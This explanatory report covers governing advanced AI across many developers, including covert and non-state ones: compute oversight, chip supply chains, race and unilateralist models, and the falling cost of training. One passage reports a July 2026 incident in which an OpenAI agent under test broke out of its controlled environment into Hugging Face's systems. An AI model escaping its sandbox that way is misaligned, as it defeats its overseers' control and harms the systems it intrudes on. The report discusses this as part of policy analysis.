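# Governing many developers of advanced AI, including non-state and covert ones

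## Who develops advanced AI and why oversight relies on computing power

Companies build advanced AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, by training them. They run an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text, images or other data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, until it performs well. The finished model is a file. Anyone who has the file and suitable machines can run the model and sell access to it over the internet.

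Most proposals for overseeing advanced AI development assume that a handful of large companies train the most capable models in large, visible data centres. These companies are frontier developers, meaning organisations that build models at or near the highest capability of the time. The assumption is roughly right for 2026, but it never covered every developer and may not last. States are paying for models of their own, smaller firms are training capable ones with less money, and a military or a private group could try in secret. Rules written for a few large companies may work badly in a multipolar field, where several independent actors develop advanced AI and none controls the rest.

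### Who trains frontier models and who uses them

The large companies are the easiest developers to describe. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power, or compute, five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. It gives the amounts in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that the field uses as a standard unit. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and the range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so the company that trains a model often doesn't hold the chips.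 Epoch AI estimates that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

A larger group of developers trails them. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, counts 95 notable models from 2025, though "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". Industry produced 87 of them, industry and universities together produced five, and a university alone produced one. OpenAI had the most with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Developers with fewer include DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in China and LG in South Korea. How far the others trail is partly guesswork, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind the United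 States and that the closest actor outside both countries is perhaps a couple of years behind.

Some smaller or more unusual developers have come fairly close to the leading developers. Epoch AI's list of very large training runs, as of mid-2025, includes the French start-up Mistral and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Aramco's model took about half the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, though this is a low-precision estimate.

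Governments have mostly funded advanced AI and bought it from companies, but South Korea now wants a larger role. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026) reported a plan to invest 4.7 trillion won of public equity, most of it in 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, with participating companies matching the money. The programme should start in March 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026). It will run alongside an older national project that aimed for 95 per cent of the leading models' performance, a target that became harder to reach as those models improved. Companies will do the training, so a Korean frontier training run should look much like a corporate one to an overseer.

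There is no public evidence of a military training its own frontier model. The US Department of Defense rents access to commercial ones. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that 1.7 million of the department's roughly three million personnel use its AI platform, which now offers versions of ChatGPT and Grok adapted for government. Commercial models also run on classified systems (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the military lags some way behind the frontier even though it buys frontier models.

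Non-state groups are organisations that are neither government bodies nor established companies, such as volunteer networks, criminal groups or cults. None has publicly trained a frontier model. The closest example in Stanford HAI's count is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and does about as well on several benchmarks. The institute works openly and is very different from a cult, and the comparison covers far from all benchmarks. Still, a developer evidently does not strictly need a company's budget to get good results on some tasks.

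The last kind of actor is the covert project, meaning AI development hidden from those responsible for overseeing it. A state, a company or a non-state group could run one. The counts above do not show whether any exist, because they are based on announced models.

### Training, copying and renting

An actor that wants an advanced model can train one, copy one or rent access to one, and an overseer would have to look in a different place to detect each method.

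Training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and Stanford HAI finds that leading models have trained for more than 100 days. Training also leaves records, either purchase orders or a very large account with a cloud company. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that a developer can rent data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid checks that depend on where chips are or where they were shipped.

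Copying an existing model leaves much less evidence than training one from scratch. The simplest method is to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are publicly available. A thief can also steal a closed model's parameters by hacking or with an insider's help. A third method is distillation, training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, and describes detecting which computers are running it as extremely difficult.

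An incident in July 2026 shows the value of having one's own copy of a model. An OpenAI agent under test broke out of its controlled environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to Nvidia, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Who controls intelligence?* (2026), the safety filters of closed models could not distinguish the defenders from the attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own machines, where no outside provider could refuse or log the work, and used it to analyse more than 17,000 of the agent's actions.

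A renter, by contrast, sends every request through the provider's servers. The provider has an account name, a payment record and the content of the requests, and it can cut off access. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. Anthropic concluded that it could not reliably comply, so it shut down access for everyone, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported. A provider can therefore cut off access within hours, but it may not know its customers well enough to cut off only some of them.

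### From chips and days to FLOP

The size of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one task, and the conversion from a cluster to a training run is a multiplication:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × utilisation × seconds

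Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Take 10,000 H100s running for 100 days. Epoch AI's figures imply a peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100 working with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation in their costings, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. The result is

10,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.5 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

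An H100 works at about half the speed with 16-bit numbers, which many developers have used, so the total halves. Reversing the calculation gives the cluster that a known model would need. The FLOP totals below are estimates by Epoch AI and by Scher and colleagues. The other two columns are calculated from the assumptions above and the 10.2 kilowatts that Sastry and colleagues cite for a unit of eight H100s, before cooling and networking. These two columns do not describe the hardware that the developers actually used.

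| Model | Training FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | about 460 | 0.6 megawatts |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | about 2,400 | 3 megawatts |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | about 4,400 | 6 megawatts |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | about 58,000 | 74 megawatts |

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run for which it has a figure is Grok 4. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 if the trend continued. Laws that impose duties above a compute threshold, such as the European Union's 10^25 FLOP, also measure compute in FLOP.

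Each total covers only one successful training run, and a developer needs much more compute than that. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A developer copying a known method could skip many of those experiments, which is one reason followers can be smaller than leaders.

Because clusters use different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power on paper. Nvidia is expected to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents, or about four per chip. At that rate, South Korea's 10,000 chips would equal roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents, and probably more, since they are Rubin chips, the newest generation in Nvidia's 2026 output. Running them for 100 days would yield about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, two-thirds of the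 compute used to train Grok 4. For around $3.5 billion, a middle-sized state can therefore buy enough computing power for a training run close in size to the largest on the public record, though the true frontier will be well beyond that by 2027.

### Why chips became the handle

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking or restricting the chips and data centres it needs. Sastry and 18 colleagues from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes made the case for it in February 2024. They began with a model's inputs: data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Data and algorithms are almost effortless to copy, and governments have a poor record of restricting such things (the United States tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s). Skilled people are hard to count usefully, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may control them. Sastry and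 colleagues thought chips, by contrast, were governable because of four properties.

First, large clusters are detectable. The paper's example is a cluster of 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs a building, a grid connection and permits to match. The paper concedes that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal what runs in it.

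Chips are excludable as well: one chip does one user's work at a time, and whoever holds it can unplug it.

An inspector with access to AI chips can measure computing power by counting them and looking up their speed. Outsiders have a harder time estimating how much computing power a training run used, because leading developers have stopped publishing the details. When Epoch AI has to infer a training total from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and in one test, on DeepSeek-v2, the estimate was off by a factor of 4.6. Errors of that size hardly matter for telling a frontier run from a student project, but they matter a lot when a law sets a specific threshold.

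The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. The UN board adds a more basic condition, that compute is necessary, and the rest of the argument depends heavily on it. If capable models came to need little compute, being able to see and count it easily would not help much. The amount of compute needed for any given capability has been falling.

Sastry and colleagues also argued for monitoring training, not only use, because no regulator could find every place where a model runs. Control therefore has to come earlier, while the project is still large. In their comparison, they rated trained models "low" on detectability. Compute governance therefore targets training, and they wrote that small-scale dangers, such as specialised military AI, would probably need a different approach.

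### The supply chain, and how far China has changed it

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market for this memory.

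Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated since 2024. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at over 90 per cent, while Stanford HAI now puts its share of the world's AI compute at just over 60 per cent, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The two figures measure different things, so the real decline is smaller than it looks. Manufacturing has hardly changed, and TSMC still makes almost every leading AI chip. Factories are also a better place to count chips than design firms.

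China could be the one important exception. US export controls deny its firms the best chips, advanced lithography machines and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory, but its own chip industry has grown under these controls. Domestic makers delivered 1.65 million of the four million AI processors sold in China in 2025, or 41 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Huawei, the largest of them, says it has deployed more than 1,000 of its large multi-chip systems and that its next chip is three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

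Huawei's output of AI chips is small on a world scale. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, or at most 6 per cent allowing for error. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, arrived at 4 per cent using production assumptions that it called very aggressive. Part of Huawei's output has also depended on the supply chain it is meant to replace. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of such parts to run out in 2026.

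Memory is the tightest constraint. No Chinese firm yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume, and only 20 to 30 per cent of the parts made by the most advanced of them, CXMT, are usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei relied on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The shortage has already raised AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, according to Reuters reporting relayed in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026).

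Four per cent of Nvidia's output is a severe disadvantage commercially, but it is enough to matter for oversight. At the rate in the table above, 880,000 H100-equivalents would make 15 clusters large enough to train Grok 4. That overstates what China could do with them, because half of Huawei's 2026 chips are designed for running models rather than training them, and because its software gets less out of each chip. Still, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* noted that Chinese developers have begun to train some models on domestic chips. There is therefore a second supply chain that Nvidia's sales records do not cover. It runs mostly through Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC, and CXMT, so the Chinese government could easily count its output, but it is unclear whether anyone else could.

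Smaller actors, such as a firm, a militia or a cult, cannot manufacture AI chips and have to buy, rent, smuggle or steal them, which makes chips an attractive point of control when there are many developers. But chip-based oversight was designed for large projects. The 460 H100s in the top row of the table would draw about as much power as 470 American homes and could sit in an ordinary commercial building, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to the frontier when it appeared in January 2025. Evidence is needed on how small, poor or secretive an actor can be before monitoring chips no longer detects it.

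## What theory says about adding more developers

If chip monitoring misses small or secret developers, the consequences depend on how much each extra developer adds to the danger. Economists and philosophers have modeled this since 2013. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes to fit the models to, so their percentages illustrate how a mechanism works and are not forecasts. The models are still useful because their disagreements have identifiable causes.

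### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

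A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team can gain by changing its own level while the others keep theirs.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

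s = µ/(en), and so a disaster probability of 1 − µ/(en),

as long as µ is less than en. Above that, every team chooses complete safety. With more rivals a team wins less often, so it expects to pay less often for its own carelessness, while cutting a corner helps it as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case in which each team knows only its own capability and the case in which every team's capability is public. The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5. A team that drops all precautions can make up the whole gap between the least capable possible team and the most capable when µ = 1, but only a quarter of it when µ = 4.

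| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, sometimes by a lot. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability, where the risk falls from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. These teams take risks only when they are weak, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. Ignorance is the safest condition in every column because it is the only one with zero risk.

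When capabilities are public, the leader's safety in this model depends only on its lead over the second team, so adding a small non-state group that is clearly far behind has no effect. But such a group is much more likely to follow than to win, and the model ends at the first success, so it leaves out a follower who builds the same dangerous system two years later.

### Why newer models disagree about numbers

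Recent work mostly supports the worry about extra competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources, each dividing its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) even though reaching it has negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that this happens because a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. In the model, when there are few firms, giving each more resources can make the race safer because they can do more safety work. Restricting compute could therefore backfire.

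Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, worked out how much danger a laboratory must avert before it will accept a month's delay. The reduction in hazard has to reach

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. In Gan's calibration this comes to 5.0 per cent a month for two laboratories, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. A common rule that binds all of them would accept the delay at 0.25 per cent. The probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 with three and 81 with four or five. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so only the differences between the figures are results of the model. They come from incentives alone, since Gan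 scaled each laboratory's hazard down as the number grew.

In this model, a rule that covers only some laboratories reduces risk much less than one that covers them all. If one of three laboratories slows to the pace set by the common rule, risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of developers, a year before co-writing the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In the 2025 model, each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and if any developer crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Two is the worst number of competitors. With more, loosening restrictions slightly further is less likely to decide who wins, but the catastrophe is just as bad for the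 developer who causes it.

Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and looser restrictions help only moderately in the contest (Polborn's α = 3). If risk rises linearly as restrictions loosen, the probability of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is about 7 per cent with two developers and 5 per cent with five. There is always a worse equilibrium in which every developer drops all restrictions.

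Polborn's result assumes that the developers are equally careful and that each values winning less than avoiding catastrophe. An extra developer who is as careful as the others adds no risk, because all of them face the same threshold. But even if every developer meets the second assumption, the most reckless one sets the level of risk for everyone, because the others gain nothing by holding back once it has loosened its restrictions. If just one of the five developers valued winning as much as avoiding catastrophe, the 5 per cent risk would rise to 29 per cent.

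Models also disagree about whether secrecy is harmful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are possible. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found information harmful because the teams in their model choose once and can't respond to what they learn. Real development takes years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to covert projects.

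### The chance that somebody acts

Adding developers can increase the danger even when nobody is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want the common good and can each take some action alone. Each agent estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore be taken if even one agent wrongly estimates its value as positive, which becomes more likely as the number of agents grows. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, who thought a few could do little harm, did so, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

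If each of N agents has an independent probability p of acting wrongly, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each agent independently has a 2 per cent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is about 10 per cent with five agents and 64 per cent with fifty. Publishing the parameters of a dangerous model is an example, since one release is enough and nobody can recall the copies.

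Independence is a strong assumption here. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that AI developers use increasingly similar methods and that many systems derive from a few underlying models, so they may inherit the same flaws. If half of each actor's 2 per cent risk comes from a misjudgement that all of them share and half from one of its own, the chance of at least one reckless act is about 6 per cent for five actors and 40 per cent for fifty. If the misjudgement were entirely shared, the chance would stay at 2 per cent however many actors there were, but they would all go wrong together. Choi and colleagues also find that similarity makes two competing firms more likely to deploy too early.

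The 64 per cent figure rises if some actors are more likely to act than others, even when the average stays the same. If one of the fifty has a 50 per cent chance of acting and the other 49 have about 1 per cent each, the average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of at least one act is 70 per cent. The actors may also influence one another, since a reckless release could inspire imitators or provoke a crackdown. The 64 per cent could therefore be much too high or much too low, and the number of actors matters less than the formula suggests if most of them copy each other's judgement.

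Well-meaning agents can correct for the curse by estimating, before they act, what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has declined. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but the best threshold for acting rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two agents and to 1 with four. The forum essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses this point to argue that the curse isn't a general flaw of acting alone. Another, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour their rule against acting alone.

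Both objections apply best to responsible laboratories. A cult that wants to cause harm isn't acting on a misjudgment, so humility and consultation won't make it less likely to act.

### If one small group is enough

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns what happens when the number of capable actors becomes very large. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", according to the forum digest *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*. In that condition, states have little capacity to prevent crimes before they happen, there is little effective global governance, and people have very diverse motives. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, another summary of his paper, reports that he defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death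 of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

Nick Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment imagines that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and an electric current. Even if governments banned nuclear physics or tried to confiscate the materials, societies might still break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. This is because if a million people could build such a weapon and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year, someone would almost certainly use one that year.

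Bostrom argues that if the hypothesis is true, safety would require much stronger global governance and policing, though he did not set out to prove the hypothesis itself. States would need real-time surveillance reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for any individual or small group to commit an illegal act that is strongly condemned.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubts that technology is heading that way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Surveillance on that scale could itself be catastrophic, because it would let whoever ran it suppress all opposition, perhaps permanently.

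Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so it is nothing like the "easy nukes" scenario. Running a copied model is closer, because it takes perhaps a few dozen. But the analogy holds only if the model would also let a small group do enormous damage before anyone could stop it, and being able to run it on so few chips doesn't establish that.

### The case for several developers

An extra developer might also reduce risk, which the arguments so far leave out. A rival with comparable models can test a competitor's claims, hire its dissatisfied staff and offer customers an alternative. It can also set a better example. UChicago Harris reports that in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could make private competitors more cautious. Adding a developer can therefore lower the risk even in a model where having fewer is generally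 safer.

Monopoly has dangers of its own. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an AI strong enough to defeat foreign militaries would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their own country. This would make a coup much easier and leave democracy dependent on their goodwill. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Maintaining the monopoly would also require finding and stopping every other project, which would bring back much of the surveillance that critics of the vulnerable world hypothesis fear.

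Open development can spread defences as well as dangers. Hugging Face could analyse the July 2026 attack on its systems because it had an open-weight model that no provider could switch off. Gan argues more formally that if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would have to account for the full hazard of its own research. They would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan adds that in practice releases come late, laboratories keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also leaves out outsiders who misuse the findings, which is the main worry about non-state groups.

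These arguments are strong against a single project but give much less support to an unlimited number. The second, third and fourth developers provide most of the mutual checking, while the fiftieth adds little checking and is one more developer that might act recklessly. A covert project provides no checking, since nobody can compare its claims with anything.

### Why a national race project may defeat itself

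A state facing many rival developers might try to get so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Katzke and Futerman examine the proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build artificial superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They grant its supporters' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. They argue that these same premises make the project extremely dangerous.

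A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack or sabotage the project before it is completed. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals were unaware of the stakes, could not see the project, or thought they might win. If rivals were unaware of the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman consider it implausible that a project of the necessary scale could be kept secret. Rivals who thought they might win would be close behind, leaving no time for caution. If rivals can steal the results through espionage, the project also speeds them up. A Lawfare article similarly argues that AI knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often accelerates competitors.

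A project that survives all this still has to control what it builds. A decisive advantage implies very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, and these evaluations are much less useful to a developer who won't stop when the results are bad. A project that solved the control problem would then face the concentration of power described above. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on this analysis and warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

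Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability q, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better whenever q exceeds 1/9. This is why they think even imperfect verification could be enough.

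The more rivals a state faces, the more confident it must be that each one won't race. Suppose a single racer would ruin the bargain and the rivals decide independently. With the same payoffs, a state needs to be about 64 per cent confident in each of five rivals, or about 96 per cent confident in each of fifty. Katzke and Futerman assume that only well-resourced states could build superintelligence. They accept that control would get harder if better algorithms shrank the necessary training runs or developers could spread them over many sites.

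In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show that whether states race depends heavily on the payoffs. In their model of two states, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their formulas yield two thresholds when the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, they face a trust dilemma. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races to catch up. The researchers expect that more players would shrink the range in which a pause makes sense, but they haven't modelled this.

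*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the size of a catastrophe that hits winner and loser alike does not affect each player's choice between deploying and waiting. It does in the model of Roussel and colleagues, because a state that pauses lowers the chance of catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little behavioural evidence that falling behind leads competitors to develop AI less safely, but the finding came from exploratory analysis of a short, artificial race.

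### What evidence could settle

Some of these disputes are about values. Enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model is a preference, and so is the amount of surveillance a society will accept to avoid a disaster. Two governments could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether foreign domination is nearly as bad as extinction. But part of what looks like enmity is a forecast of what the rival would do after winning, which evidence could change.

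Other disputes are about facts, such as whether cutting corners wins races, how far developers' failures coincide, whether defences spread as fast as attacks, and whether a state could hide a large project. Katzke and Futerman mostly share the values of those who support a national race project, including the defence of liberal democracy, but disagree with them about how a race would affect those values.

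Nearly all of this depends on the cost of entry, because every formula above takes the number of developers as given. If a dangerous capability costs billions of dollars to build, only a few states and companies can build it, they can watch one another, and the race models apply. If it costs what a small firm can borrow, there could be thousands of developers, and the chance that at least one is reckless or malicious matters much more than how any two of them compete.

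## Measurements of what a given capability costs to train

The largest training runs get more expensive every year, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in frontier training costs at 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI also reports that compute per run grows fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6. A dollar spent on chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year earlier. These figures are roughly consistent, since 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which covers everything the company runs and not just training, also rose, from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

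*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives examples of how the cost of training a given capability falls over time. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. For a developer with modest capital, the important number is how fast these costs fall.

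### How researchers estimate the gains

Better chips account for part of the fall in training costs. This part is easier to measure because chips have prices and published speeds. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

The rest comes from better algorithms and better data, which together are usually called algorithmic progress. If an old method needs compute C to reach some score and a new method needs only C/f, the efficiency gain is f. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes two ways to estimate how fast f grows. One is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute over time, and fit a line through them. The other is to fit a statistical model of compute, release date and performance to data from many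 AI models, and attribute any improvement that compute can't explain to better methods.

Most of the estimates in the table come from Ho's collection. The image recognition row converts a figure from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), and the third row is the main result of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training is the later stage, in which a developer teaches the model to follow instructions or reason at length.

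| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× |
| Language models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Language models, mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Cheapest models to reach a given score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's own best guess, all training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

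The last two ranges are 80 per cent intervals around an overall judgement (20× for the fourth row), and the others are 95 per cent intervals. The intervals are wide because developers rarely publish their training compute and because benchmarks become outdated within a year or two, which leaves few models to compare over a long period. The statistical models also need strong assumptions. One of Ho's models assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

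The fourth row bears most directly on followers. Aaron Scher, in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025), separates progress at the frontier from catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reach a level already achieved. Scher took scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and, for each level of the index, tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach it. That compute fell by a factor of 16 a year at the median level and by a factor of 57 on a weighted average. The factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000, so the method is fragile.

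Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind first objected that the result came from two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got 16 and 44, and Shah withdrew the point. Other objections remained. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and reasoning models move part of the cost from training to use. Even so, Shah agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up. Followers can also train on text written by stronger models, so a fast rate of catch-up doesn't show that an isolated project could keep pace.

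### A worked example

Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed by a factor a each year and that better chips cut the price of compute by a factor h. Then

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ (a × h)^t.

With a = 3 and h = 1.37, the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 4.11 a year. A capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $24 million after one year, $5.9 million after two and $1.4 million after three. Somebody with $1 million would have to wait about 3.3 years, and somebody with $100,000 about 4.9. If the cost of a frontier training run grew by a factor of 3.5 a year, it would rise from $100 million to $4.3 billion in three years.

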